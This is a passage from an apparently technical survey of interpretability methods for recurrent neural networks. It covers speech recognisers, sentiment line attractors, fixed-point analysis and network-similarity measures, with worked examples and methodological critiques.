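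| Source of the predicted boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.54 |
| Conventional clustering, without gates | 81.61 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.15 |
| GRU reset gate | 78.94 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.75 |
| One boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |
| LSTM output gate | 61.97 |

This is much better evidence than a plot of one utterance because it covers the whole test set and includes competing methods. It confirms that some gates carry boundary information and shows that the LSTM's output gate predicts boundaries no better than a regular beat. But clustering did almost as well as the best gate, and the researchers report each method's score at its best threshold, so a difference of less than one point means little. The gates may simply respond to changes in the sound, so adding the R-value of an untrained network's gates to the table would be useful.

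Wang and colleagues also note that the GRU gates varied over time somewhat like the LSTM's forget gate. In their equations, a high forget gate keeps the old value while a high update gate replaces it, so similar curves would indicate opposite behavior. If their software used the reverse GRU convention, which is also common, a high update gate would keep the old value too, and similar curves would indicate similar behavior.

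### LSTM and GRU memory in a speech recogniser

In *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2016) used pictures to compare how LSTMs and GRUs store information. They trained recognisers with one to six recurrent layers of 512 units on 37,318 utterances from the Wall Street Journal speech collection. The GRUs made slightly fewer word errors at every depth. To look for the reason, the researchers used histograms, t-SNE plots and an experiment with noise.

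Tang and colleagues picked 50 units at random from each layer and plotted a histogram of each unit's cell values over 500 utterances. (They call the GRU's state a cell as well.) Most LSTM values were near zero, with some very large ones, which the plots cut off at ±10. Most GRU values were near −1 or +1, especially in higher layers. Tang and colleagues concluded that LSTMs represent information with large values in some units, whereas GRUs use contrasts between units, and that information is therefore more distributed in GRUs.

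Choosing the units at random is good practice, but histograms of separate units can't show whether a code is local or distributed. Suppose two GRU units each have an activation of +1 in half of all frames and −1 in the other half, and half of all frames are voiced (the vocal cords vibrate). In one network, unit 1 is at +1 for voiced frames and −1 for the rest. In another, the two units have the same sign for voiced frames and opposite signs for the rest, so neither unit's activation alone predicts voicing. The first network has a local code for voicing and the second has a distributed one, but all four histograms are the same.

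The scale of the plots also exaggerates the contrast, because LSTM cell values are unbounded and GRU values aren't. A cell value of 0.5 looks close to zero on an axis that runs to 10, but its tanh is 0.46. Plotting $\tanh(c)$ for the LSTM would have been fairer. One could find out which network's code is more distributed by counting how many units a probe needs to identify phonemes in each.

Tang and colleagues next used t-SNE to plot the cell vectors at every frame of an utterance. The LSTM's path was much smoother than the GRU's, and they inferred that the LSTM remembers more. The GRU's path became smoother in higher layers, which they took to mean that those layers remember more than the lower ones.

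Some smoothness is inevitable here. Each input contained the current frame and two on either side, so four of its five frames appeared again in the next input. This affects both networks equally and can't explain the difference between them, but the different ranges of their cells might. Suppose one LSTM cell rises by 0.1 at every frame, while the other 511 fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.05 and retain nothing. The average squared distance between two frames $k$ steps apart is then about

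$$2.6 + 0.01k^2$$

The 2.6 comes from the 511 fluctuating cells and is about the same for every pair of frames. Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't affect t-SNE, so it would arrange the frames roughly in order along a smooth curve. That curve would reflect the memory of only one of the 512 cells. A GRU unit couldn't dominate the distances like this for long because its value is bounded.

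A jagged path doesn't prove that memory is short, either. The two-unit network that rotates its state by 90° at every step jumps around the plane, yet it retains its input until it is used for the output. A better measure of smoothness would rescale the cells and compare, in the full state space, the average step with the average distance between randomly chosen frames. This would still measure how fast the state changes rather than how long it retains information.

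The noise experiment measures memory more directly. Tang and colleagues inserted a segment of noise into an utterance and plotted how much the cell values at each frame differed from those in the undisturbed run. In the LSTM, some cells still differed almost until the end of the utterance, even in the top layer. In the GRU, the difference lasted only a few frames. The audio after the noise is the same in both runs, so any later difference must come from the noise, and this is good evidence that the LSTM retained that noise for longer.

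The difference in cell state $c$ after noise is inserted is weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that the GRU is more robust in noisy conditions. A large difference in $c$ may have almost no effect on the output if the cell is already far from zero or its output gate is shut. The paper doesn't report word error rates with the noise inserted. Noise is also an unusual test of memory, since a network that quickly discards it might still retain speech. One could repeat the test by replacing an early word with another of the same length and measuring how long the states and predictions differ.

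### A redesign that reduced errors

*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) notes that visualisation has led to simpler designs for speech recognisers. Tang and colleagues used their pictures to redesign the LSTM. A GRU updates its memory last in each step, while an LSTM updates it before computing its output gate. The team reordered the LSTM's top layer to update its memory last, as in a GRU, and called this a lazy update.

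| Recurrent layers | LSTM | LSTM with lazy update | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.96% | 10.18% | 10.76% |
| 2 | 9.97% | 9.48% | 9.47% |
| 4 | 9.67% | 9.10% | 9.32% |

The figures are word error rates. The lazy update helped at all three depths, and the four-layer version did better than the GRU. Its t-SNE path was also less smooth. The researchers concluded that short memory may be an important reason the GRU performs well, noting that a phoneme typically lasts no more than 50 frames.

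The improvement is useful whether or not this explanation is right. With four layers, the reordered network makes about 100 fewer errors, assuming the 1,049 test utterances average 17 words. But besides changing the length of its memory, reordering an LSTM changes which cell values the output gate uses and how the training signal travels back through the layer, and either could have reduced the errors. The only evidence that the new network had a shorter memory is another t-SNE plot, so the argument relies on the same doubtful measure twice.

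One could test the explanation by shortening the memory without reordering anything, for example by capping the forget gates at 0.95, and checking whether errors fall. One could also apply the lazy update and repeat the noise experiment. If errors fell but the noise lasted as long as before, short memory couldn't be the reason.

Their second redesign added shortcut connections around the recurrent layers, partly because gates in higher layers looked alike. This reduced word error rates by 0.09 to 0.22 percentage points. Shortcuts had already worked well in image networks, so they might well have helped here even if the gates had not looked alike.

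### Phonemes and accents in whole layers

In *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) tested whole layers of a network that matched spoken captions to photographs. The network had five recurrent layers of 512 units and was trained without phoneme labels. One test used three syllables, such as "be", "me" and "my". "My" shares a consonant with "me" but not with "be", so a layer's state for "my" should be closer to its state for "me" than to its state for "be". The test requires no trained probe, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

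The input features scored 72%, the first two recurrent layers 83% and 84%, and the fifth 75%. The final vector for the whole caption scored 67%, less than the input. The lower layers scored higher than the input, which shows that they made phonemes easier to distinguish than they were in the sound. A classifier trained to identify phonemes also did best on the first two recurrent layers.

Alishahi and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell which of two synonyms a caption contained. The classifier did this easily from any recurrent layer but had considerably more difficulty with the final vector, so the network discards much of the sound of the words only at the end. They warn that any single analysis may mislead, because the result depends on the choice of classifier, clustering method or distance measure.

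Prasad and Jyothi (2020), in *How Accents Confound*, examined a recogniser with five LSTM layers trained on 960 hours of American speech. Its word error rate was 20.4% on American accents and 49.1% on Indian ones. They plotted the ten most frequent phonemes with t-SNE, and the American clusters looked slightly better formed. They called such plots limiting and relied on measurements instead.

A classifier choosing among seven accents did best on the first recurrent layer, with about 33% accuracy compared with 14% for guessing. An estimate of the information about accent in each state also rose from the convolutional layers to this layer, then fell. This layer runs both forward and backward, so each state can combine evidence about the accent from the whole recording, while a convolutional frame covers only a short stretch. The information in each state can therefore rise even though the layer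 can't create information that is absent from its inputs.

This mixing is a problem for any plot that colours states by the current phoneme. Prasad and Jyothi used derivatives to estimate how much each phoneme in the audio contributed to a state. The current phoneme contributed most about 70% of the time in the second recurrent layer and only 45% in the fourth. Derivatives can mislead, but if these figures are roughly right, some other phoneme contributed more than the labelled one to most states in the fourth layer.

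Their phoneme classifiers became more accurate toward the top layer, whereas in the caption network phonemes were clearest near the bottom. This is probably because a recogniser has to output spelling, while the caption network has to match meaning. The test data also matters. When Prasad and Jyothi ran phoneme classifiers for the same recogniser on TIMIT, accuracy dipped at the top layer.

### Units that prefer certain phonemes

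EARSHOT is a deliberately simple model of human word recognition, with one layer of 512 LSTM units that processes speech in 10-millisecond steps. Magnuson and colleagues trained it to output an arbitrary code for each of 1,000 words, without phoneme labels. They scored each unit's preference for a phoneme by counting how many of the other 38 phonemes produced a clearly weaker response. They used absolute activations because the sign of an LSTM unit's activation is arbitrary.

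By this measure, 239 units preferred certain phonemes. The number depends on what counts as clearly weaker. The article describes a difference of 0.3 over the first 100 milliseconds of the sound. The accompanying *Supplementary Materials* (Magnuson, You and colleagues, 2020) describe a difference of 0.15 over the first 60 milliseconds, a threshold that made preferences about as sparse as in human brain recordings. Either window may miss a lot, because about 35% of the units responded after a delay and another 29% had complex responses.

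Magnuson and colleagues also compared the whole layer with recordings from the human auditory cortex. For each system, they calculated how different the responses to every pair of phonemes were, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation was 0.607. A plain table of phonetic features, such as whether a sound is nasal or voiced, correlated more strongly with the brain data, at 0.652. The network and the brain are both sensitive to phonetic structure, but the match isn't evidence that they process it in the same way. The researchers expect that EARSHOT depends on complex population responses instead of single-phoneme detectors.

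Brodbeck, Hannagan and Magnuson (2025), in *Recurrent neural networks as neuro-computational models of human speech recognition*, used successors to EARSHOT to predict magnetic brain signals from people listening to words. They summed activity within groups of units rather than weighting each unit separately, because a regression with hundreds of units can pick out the few that resemble the brain signal by chance. One single-layer network improved the predictions by 11.2% over a baseline of acoustic features. Summing makes this result more trustworthy but less specific, because the sums show when groups of units are active but not what they represent.

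Grouping units can also introduce errors. Networks with several layers at first seemed to predict the brain signal better than single-layer networks, but they had more groups, one per layer. When Brodbeck and colleagues divided a single-layer network into clusters of units with similar activity, the version with one output per word predicted the signal better than its deeper counterparts grouped by layer.

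Unit-level work on speech now extends to general-purpose audio models. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tested whether the neurons that respond to a speaker's gender in one speech collection also do so in another. The overlap was clear in a model trained without labels and negligible in one trained with them. This is also a good test for recurrent units, because a unit that seems to track gender in one collection may instead track that collection's microphones or most frequent speakers.

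### One phoneme in different positions

A network that repeats words has to distinguish "gum" from "mug", which contain the same phonemes in a different order. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) investigates how a word-repetition LSTM does this, using the same network from which Dager and colleagues removed single units. The network receives phoneme symbols instead of audio, which avoids the problem of overlapping frames.

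They joined the hidden and cell states into one vector $z$ and measured what each phoneme added, $\Delta z_i = z_i - z_{i-1}$. The additions got smaller from the start of a word to the end, as predicted by an earlier theory in which the direction of an addition encodes the phoneme's identity and its size encodes the phoneme's position. But the direction also changed with position. Additions for the same phoneme were similar at neighbouring positions and close to perpendicular at distant ones. A single unit might therefore respond strongly to /m/ at the start of a word and hardly at all, or with the opposite sign, near the end.

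Neighbouring phonemes could also have caused the change of direction, so Momeni and colleagues edited the state. To replace one phoneme with another at position $p$, they computed

$$z' = z + \phi(p)\odot(x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})$$

where $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$ are vectors for the two phonemes and $\phi(p)$ adjusts the change to the position. The edit succeeded if the unchanged decoder then produced exactly the intended sequence. When that sequence wasn't a real word, a version of $\phi$ that both shrank and rotated with position succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the formula from the earlier theory. Swapping a separate subspace for each position never worked.

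The edits use only the position and the two phonemes, so the advantage of rotation can't come from the surrounding sounds. Extra flexibility doesn't explain it either, because the rotating version has fewer parameters than the earlier formula. Adding rotation to a version that only shrank raised its success rate from 64% to 72%.

Momeni and colleagues also plotted the fitted $\phi$ with PCA, and the positions formed a neat spiral. The plot adds little evidence, because they had built both the shrinking and the rotation into the formula.

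## Finding the dynamics behind a projection

A path in a projection shows where the hidden state goes but not what moves it. Each new input may push the state, or the recurrent weights may carry it along, and the path can look the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, researchers study the update function directly. They remove the input, look for states where the network comes to rest, and calculate how the state moves after a small push away from each one.

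### Fixed points and memory times

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged when the input is held constant, usually at zero. In the earlier two-unit network, where each unit's new value is three quarters of its own old value plus a quarter of the other's, every state in which the two units are equal is a fixed point. These states form a line, and the network can store any number because it can stay at any point on that line. This is the simplest example of a line attractor.

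In a trained network with hundreds of units, nobody can find the fixed points by looking at the weights. Running the network without input until it settles finds only the stable ones. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, therefore proposed a numerical search. For a network that runs in discrete steps, the search minimises

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

This is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point. The search keeps the weights constant and adjusts $h$ to reduce $q$. It starts from many states that the network visited during its task, which keeps it close to the states that matter. If the final $q$ is tiny but not zero, $h$ is a *slow point*, which can serve as a fixed point for as long as the task lasts.

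How slow a point must be depends on the task. In the sentiment study described below, points counted as slow enough if the average squared change per unit was under $10^{-8}$, so a typical unit changed by less than 0.0001 per step. Even if that unit kept drifting in the same direction at that rate for a 175-word review, it would change by less than 0.02 in total.

The next step is to calculate the Jacobian at each fixed point $h^*$:

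$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}$$

If something displaces the state from $h^*$ by a small amount $\Delta h$, the displacement after one step is approximately $J\,\Delta h$. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of $J$, this only multiplies the displacement by a number $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. After $k$ steps, the displacement is $\lambda^k$ times its original size. The corresponding memory time is

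$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln|\lambda||}$$

When $|\lambda|$ is below 1, this is the number of steps the displacement takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. The half-life, which was used earlier for forget gates, is about 0.69 times as long.

| $\lvert\lambda\rvert$ | Memory time in steps | Left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 84% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 17% |
| 0.9 | about 10 | practically nothing |

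Long memory times are only rough estimates, because changing $\lambda$ from 0.999 to 0.9995 doubles the memory time to 2,000 steps.

In the two-unit network, the eigenvalues are 1 for the sum of the units and 0.5 for their difference. The sum therefore lasts forever, while the difference has a memory time of 1.4 steps. Displacements grow if an eigenvalue's size is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and rotate the state by their angle at each step. The network that turns its state by 90° at every step has two eigenvalues of size 1, which correctly shows that it loses nothing, although its path jumps around the plane. Eigenvalues are therefore a better measure of memory than the smoothness of a path, the measure Tang and colleagues used for their speech recognisers.

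### Three small tasks

Sussillo and Barak first trained a network of 1,000 units to retain the most recent pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, their search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each possible combination of the three values. Sixteen were *saddles*, which attract the state from every direction except one. Along that direction, tiny pushes in opposite ways send the state to different memories.

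To test whether the network uses the saddles, they took one transition between two memories and increased the strength of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse strengthened, the state passed closer to a saddle, then crossed over to the other memory. This is good evidence that the saddle lies on the border between the two memories. A PCA plot of normal runs would show the eight memories and the paths between them but not this border. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so finding a fixed point doesn't prove that it matters.

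Their second network, with 200 units, produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies specified by a constant input. They kept this input on while searching for fixed points, since removing it would have changed the system. In a projection, each wave was a loop with a fixed point in the middle. The state never came near that point, yet the rotation speed given by the Jacobian's eigenvalues there agreed closely with the required frequency. Comparing the two is a useful check on loops in PCA plots, since time shifts and random paths can also produce them. If the network generates the oscillation itself, its Jacobian at the fixed point should predict the frequency.

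The third network had to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two numbers. It had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points and only two exact fixed points. The state visibly drifted along the sheet over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but the network only had to store the numbers for a normal trial, which lasted about 30 seconds. A search limited to exact fixed points would therefore have missed most of the mechanism.

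These tasks were deliberately simple, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would help with harder ones.

### A line attractor for sentiment

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* applied the method to language. Its networks learned from reviews labelled positive or negative, unlike the next-byte network with the sentiment unit. The researchers trained four network designs on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

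The LSTM's individual units "appear inscrutable" when plotted over the first 150 words of a review. The first two principal components were much easier to interpret. The state started near the middle of the plane and moved towards one end during positive reviews and towards the other during negative ones. Two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance. In an untrained LSTM processing the same reviews, the variance was spread over many more directions, so training must have produced the simple picture.

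The search found about 500 approximate fixed points. They lay along a nearly straight line that pointed in the same direction as the readout weights, so moving along the line changes the prediction. When the researchers started the network from randomly chosen states it had visited before and gave it no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. The network is therefore usually close to the line.

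The slowest direction had a memory time of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the slowest direction would preserve 84% of the first word's effect to the end. The network can therefore keep a running total of positive and negative words.

Accuracy scores also suggest that classifying reviews mostly requires adding up evidence from individual words. A bag-of-words model, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights, classified 93.37% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.05% for the LSTM and 95.84% for the GRU. On IMDB film reviews, the bag-of-words model scored 88.53%, higher than all four recurrent networks.

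### How one word enters the running total

The *input Jacobian* $J^{\text{inp}}$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the input. For a word with input vector $x$, the immediate push is $J^{\text{inp}}x$. If no other word has an effect, what remains of this push after $k$ steps is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \,(\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}}x)$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ has a left eigenvector $\ell_a$, which determines how much of the push enters that memory, and a right eigenvector $r_a$, which is the direction in which the network stores it. In the two-unit network, these directions are the same because the weight matrix is symmetric, but in trained networks they usually differ.

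Suppose a network near its line attractor has the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Unit 1 keeps its value and adds half of unit 2's, while unit 2 halves at each step. For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is (1, 0) and the left eigenvector is (1, 1). The line attractor therefore runs along unit 1. Now suppose the word "great" pushes the state by (0, 2), and a second word pushes it by (2, −2):

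| Steps after the word | Effect of "great" | Effect of the second word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | (2, −2) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| much later | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

At first, "great" moves the state at right angles to the line, so someone watching only the position along the line would see no effect. The second word seems strongly positive, but its effect soon disappears. The left eigenvector predicts both outcomes, since $(1,1)\cdot(0,2) = 2$ for "great" and $(1,1)\cdot(2,-2) = 0$ for the second word.

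In the Yelp LSTM, this product was large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs, and close to zero for neutral words, at fixed points all along the line. The researchers also report that the top right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points, but this adds little because it follows almost automatically from having a line. If two neighbouring states are both fixed points, the displacement between them stays the same, so it must be an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1. The left eigenvector result doesn't follow from having a line, and it shows that the network turns a word's sentiment into a lasting change.

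### Where the linear account fails

To check the approximation, the researchers predicted each next state from the Jacobians at the nearest fixed point. The error was about 10% of the norm of the state vector. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside the error of a baseline that predicts no change. Many words hardly move the state, so that baseline might also have a small error.

The errors add up over many steps, and the predicted path drifts away from the real one. The linearised LSTM was much worse at classifying reviews than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about three percentage points worse, so the poor result comes from approximation errors, not from the task being too hard for a linear network.

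The linear account also ignores word order. If the final state is a sum of separate contributions, the effect of "not bad" can only be the effect of "not" plus the effect of "bad", so "not" can't reverse the effect of "bad". The paper acknowledged this. Since the gated networks did better than the bag-of-words model on Yelp, it suggested that they had some unknown mechanism for negation.

### Negation outside the main plane

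In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found this mechanism in directions that the original picture left out. They studied the GRU with 95.84% accuracy on Yelp. When they shuffled the words of each test review, its accuracy fell by about four percentage points. That is somewhat below the bag-of-words model's accuracy, probably because shuffling also places "not" before words it didn't negate in the original review.

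They began with a toy language in which the right answer was known. Its ordinary words were worth between −2 and +2. "Extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. A GRU trained to keep a running total of these values again had a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, while "extremely" pushed it off the line for one step and "not" for four. While the state was off the line, each new word had a different effect on the total.

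This suggested a way to search the real network. The input Jacobian specifies how every possible next word would push the state, so a modifier should change it. For each of the 10,000 most common words, the researchers started the GRU on the line, gave it the word and calculated

$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) - J^{\text{inp}}(h^*)$$

where $h^*$ is the state before the word and $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the state after it. They measured the size of this change as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most words barely changed the input Jacobian, but "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot. So did "zero" and "two", which may seem odd until one thinks of star ratings. "Poisoning" also passed the threshold, which the paper describes as arbitrary.

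The researchers confirmed what these changes do by multiplying them by the readout weights for 100 positive and 100 negative words. After "extremely", positive words became more positive and negative words more negative. After "not", both groups shifted the opposite way, and after "the", they barely changed.

They then ran PCA on just the states that followed modifier words, keeping the components perpendicular to the line. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance. Negating words lay on one side of this plane and intensifying words on the other. The top two components of the PCA on all the states had missed these deflections, although the network needed them to process "not bad" correctly.

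This is partly because the deflections are brief. The average memory times were 2.6 tokens for the first modifier component and 4.3 for the second, so about 2% and 10% of a deflection remain after ten tokens. PCA on all the states gives each step equal weight, so a brief deflection after an occasional word contributes little variance, however much it changes the meaning of the next word. These averages suggest that most of the effect is over within ten tokens, although the paper says that the effects last for "tens of tokens".

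### Removing the modifier directions

To test whether the GRU needs these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed them from the hidden state at every step, using three modifier components in this experiment instead of two. The sentences "This movie is awesome. I like it." and "This movie is not awesome. I don't like it." then had nearly the same effect on the prediction, while the network still added up ordinary positive and negative words. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell about as much as it did with shuffled words. Removing three random directions had a negligible effect.

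The random directions are a weak control. The GRU had at least 194 units, so three random directions contain less than 2% of the state's variance on average, and removing them may have almost no effect. A stronger control would remove three other directions with the same variance as the modifier components. But the selective damage is harder to explain away, because if removing the modifier components had just put the network into an unnatural state, it would probably also have disrupted the running total.

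The same directions also explained why the GRU's trained starting state was far from the line attractor, which had surprised the researchers. The starting state acts like the word "extremely", giving extra weight to the first words of a review. Removing the modifier component from the starting state caused 68 more errors on the test set, lowering accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. The effect is small, but removing a random plane caused no drop.

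Words at the end of a review also count more, for a different reason. A word's effect on the prediction starts out large and takes about 50 tokens to settle to its lasting value, so the review ends before the effects of the last words have settled. Adding 50 blank tokens to each review removed this advantage and reduced the number of correct answers on the test set by only 20.

### A word count with modifiers

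If this explanation is right, adding the same effects to a bag-of-words model should close most of the gap to the GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo gave the model 400 modifier words. Each changes the weights of the words after it, with an effect that decays exponentially. For example, suppose "good" normally counts as +1 and a "not" just before it adds −1.8, for a total of −0.8. With a memory time of four tokens, the same "not" would add only −0.66 to a "good" four tokens further on, for a total of +0.34.

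| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| With modifiers that rescale the normal weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| With modifiers that have their own weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With effects for the start and end of a review as well | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the full model makes up about 90% of the difference in accuracy between the bag-of-words model and the GRU. This is an unusually demanding test of an interpretation because the researchers had to turn their explanation into a working model. A control that used 400 random words as modifiers would make the result even more convincing, since the full model also has several extra weights for every word in the vocabulary, and these could explain part of the improvement. Comparing errors on individual reviews would show whether the full model and the GRU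 fail on the same ones, which similar accuracy scores can't establish.

The plain recurrent network lacked a clear modifier subspace. Shuffling the words hardly changed its accuracy, and it gave "awesome" about the same score with or without "not". The researchers suspected that plain networks could use this mechanism in principle but are hard to train.

### More than two classes

A single line is enough for two classes, because only the difference between their scores matters. With $N$ classes, adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the network has to track only $N-1$ quantities. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found attractors with $N-1$ dimensions. For three classes of news article, the fixed points formed a rough triangle with one corner for each class. Words such as "football"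 pushed the state towards the sports corner, and two slow directions preserved its position.

The number of dimensions also depended on the type of task and the data. Star ratings from one to five needed only two dimensions, because the classes have an order. Aitken and colleagues could predict such reductions by counting how often each word occurs in each class, without looking at the network. But penalising large weights more strongly could also lower the number of dimensions, so the data alone doesn't determine it.

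Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, tested the prediction on SNIPS, a collection of requests to a voice assistant. The requests fall into seven types, or intents, such as asking for the weather or playing music, with about equal numbers of each. Seven classes should require six dimensions. With 10 input units and 20 recurrent units, the GRU and the plain network needed only four components for 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five. The number varied with the type and size of the network. A 95% threshold can easily miss a small direction that affects the output, so these figures don't prove that the networks tracked fewer than six quantities.

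In the projections, each sentence followed a path from the centre outwards, and the final states formed seven clear clusters, one per intent. A GRU with 16 units had only three stable fixed points, along with four saddles, so not every cluster could have an attractor in its middle. The other networks for which the paper lists fixed points had four or five stable ones.

At least some of the clusters therefore can't be separate resting places. They show where the state is when the sentence ends, and the state might still move if the network kept running. Voice requests are short, so the network may not need to store its answer for long. One could test this by adding blank steps after each sentence and checking whether the clusters merge and the predictions change.

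### Separate clusters and correct answers

*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) covered only SNIPS. The 2026 study, by the same three researchers, extends that work to ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel. About 74% of the sentences in ATIS have the same intent, "flight". A GRU with 64 units classified 93.7% of the test sentences correctly, but always answering "flight" would have scored 71%.

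To find out why rare intents did badly, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measured two things. Separation is the silhouette score of an intent's final states, which is negative if they are closer to another intent on average. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the centre of those states and the intent's readout weights. Here are five of the 16 intents:

| Intent | Test sentences | Separation | Alignment | F1 score |
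|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 632 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Flight number | 8 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Aircraft | 9 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Meal | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Quantity | 3 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Judging a network by its clusters can be misleading. The network put the "flight number" sentences in a distinct region, but the readout identified only two of the eight correctly. The "aircraft" states overlapped, yet the readout got most of those sentences right. A plot without the readout vectors would make the network look successful on "flight number" and unsuccessful on "aircraft".

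The explanation isn't complete. "Quantity" scored well on both measures and still had a low F1 score, because the network also gave that answer to sentences with other intents. Alignment doesn't account for the length of the readout vector or the constant added to each score, either of which could favour "flight" when one class is so common. Most rare intents had only a few test sentences, so one different answer could move an intent from one pattern to another.

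### Different pictures of the same mechanism

Networks can also produce different pictures while solving a task in much the same way. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including the three-pulse memory task. The networks differed in design, size, activation function, penalty on large weights and random starting weights.

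To compare geometry, they used SVCCA, which reduces each network's states to the main principal components, then finds the linear combinations of the two networks' components that correlate most strongly. By this measure, networks of the same design resembled one another more than they resembled networks of other designs, although all of them performed well.

For the memory task, they also drew a graph of each network's fixed points. They nudged the state away from each point 100 times and recorded where it ended up, so the graph showed which fixed points lead to which others. The graphs were very similar across designs, with much the same arrangement of memories and saddles, even though SVCCA could distinguish the designs.

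The agreement was less complete in a task that required adding up one of two noisy inputs. All the designs had an approximate line attractor, but the plain network used a single slow direction, while the gated ones spread the running total over many. The attractors also varied with the activation function. The researchers left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, under 10% of the total, because their method couldn't compare them. Leaving these out makes the remaining networks look more uniform.

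More seriously, the geometric measure sometimes rated a trained network as more similar to an untrained one than to another trained network with a different activation function. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that two networks perform the same computation, and researchers should always report the score for an untrained network beside it.

### The same path from different mechanisms

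The reverse error is to infer the same mechanism from the same path. Suppose one direction of the hidden state starts at 0 and goes to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps. The following three networks all produce this path, with different inputs:

| Update | Inputs | Path | A push of 0.4 at step 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.4, then 0.4 |
| $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + u_t$ | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.2, then 0.1 |
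| $h_t = 1.5h_{t-1} + u_t$ | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6, then 0.9 |

The first network adds up its inputs and keeps the total. Activity in the second decays quickly and advances only because the input keeps growing. The third amplifies its existing activity, which drives it to one side. A projection would show three identical lines, but a small perturbation distinguishes the networks immediately.

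To find the dynamics of an artificial network, researchers can perturb its activity or calculate its Jacobian. In a brain, they often have only recordings, but they can use natural fluctuations around the average path instead. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* compares both the average paths and the fluctuations around them.

Dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, compares two systems by how their states change over time. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, describe four steps. One records sequences of states from both systems and maps them nonlinearly into a higher-dimensional space. Then one fits a matrix to each system that predicts the next step from the current one. Finally, one measures the difference between the two matrices, $A_1$ and $A_2$, after turning one to match the other as closely as possible:

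$$\min_{C}\ \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert$$

Here $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. DSA fits the matrices only to the recorded states, so it couldn't distinguish the three networks above by their identical paths. It would need recordings that also include the networks' different responses to pushes or natural fluctuations. The method doesn't need a list of fixed points, so it is useful when the state spends much of its time far from them. Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues (2024) used DSA for this reason, arguing that linearising only around fixed points doesn't describe a network's global dynamics.

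*Beyond DSA* (2026) criticises the restriction to rotations and reflections and proposes a different measure. Mathematicians call two systems topologically conjugate if a continuous, reversible change of coordinates turns every path of one into a path of the other. The paper argues that a perfect DSA match is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The Jacobian from the example with "great" shows why it isn't necessary. Compare these two matrices:

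$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both systems have eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and a linear change of coordinates turns one into the other. But the squared entries of their matrices add up to 1.5 and 1.25, and no rotation or reflection changes these sums, so a direct comparison of the matrices always finds a difference. Whether it is a mistake to treat the systems as different depends on the question. Both can store a number indefinitely, but a word's effect may take several steps to appear along the line attractor in the first system, while it appears there at once in the second.

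## Testing a hypothesis on the whole hidden state

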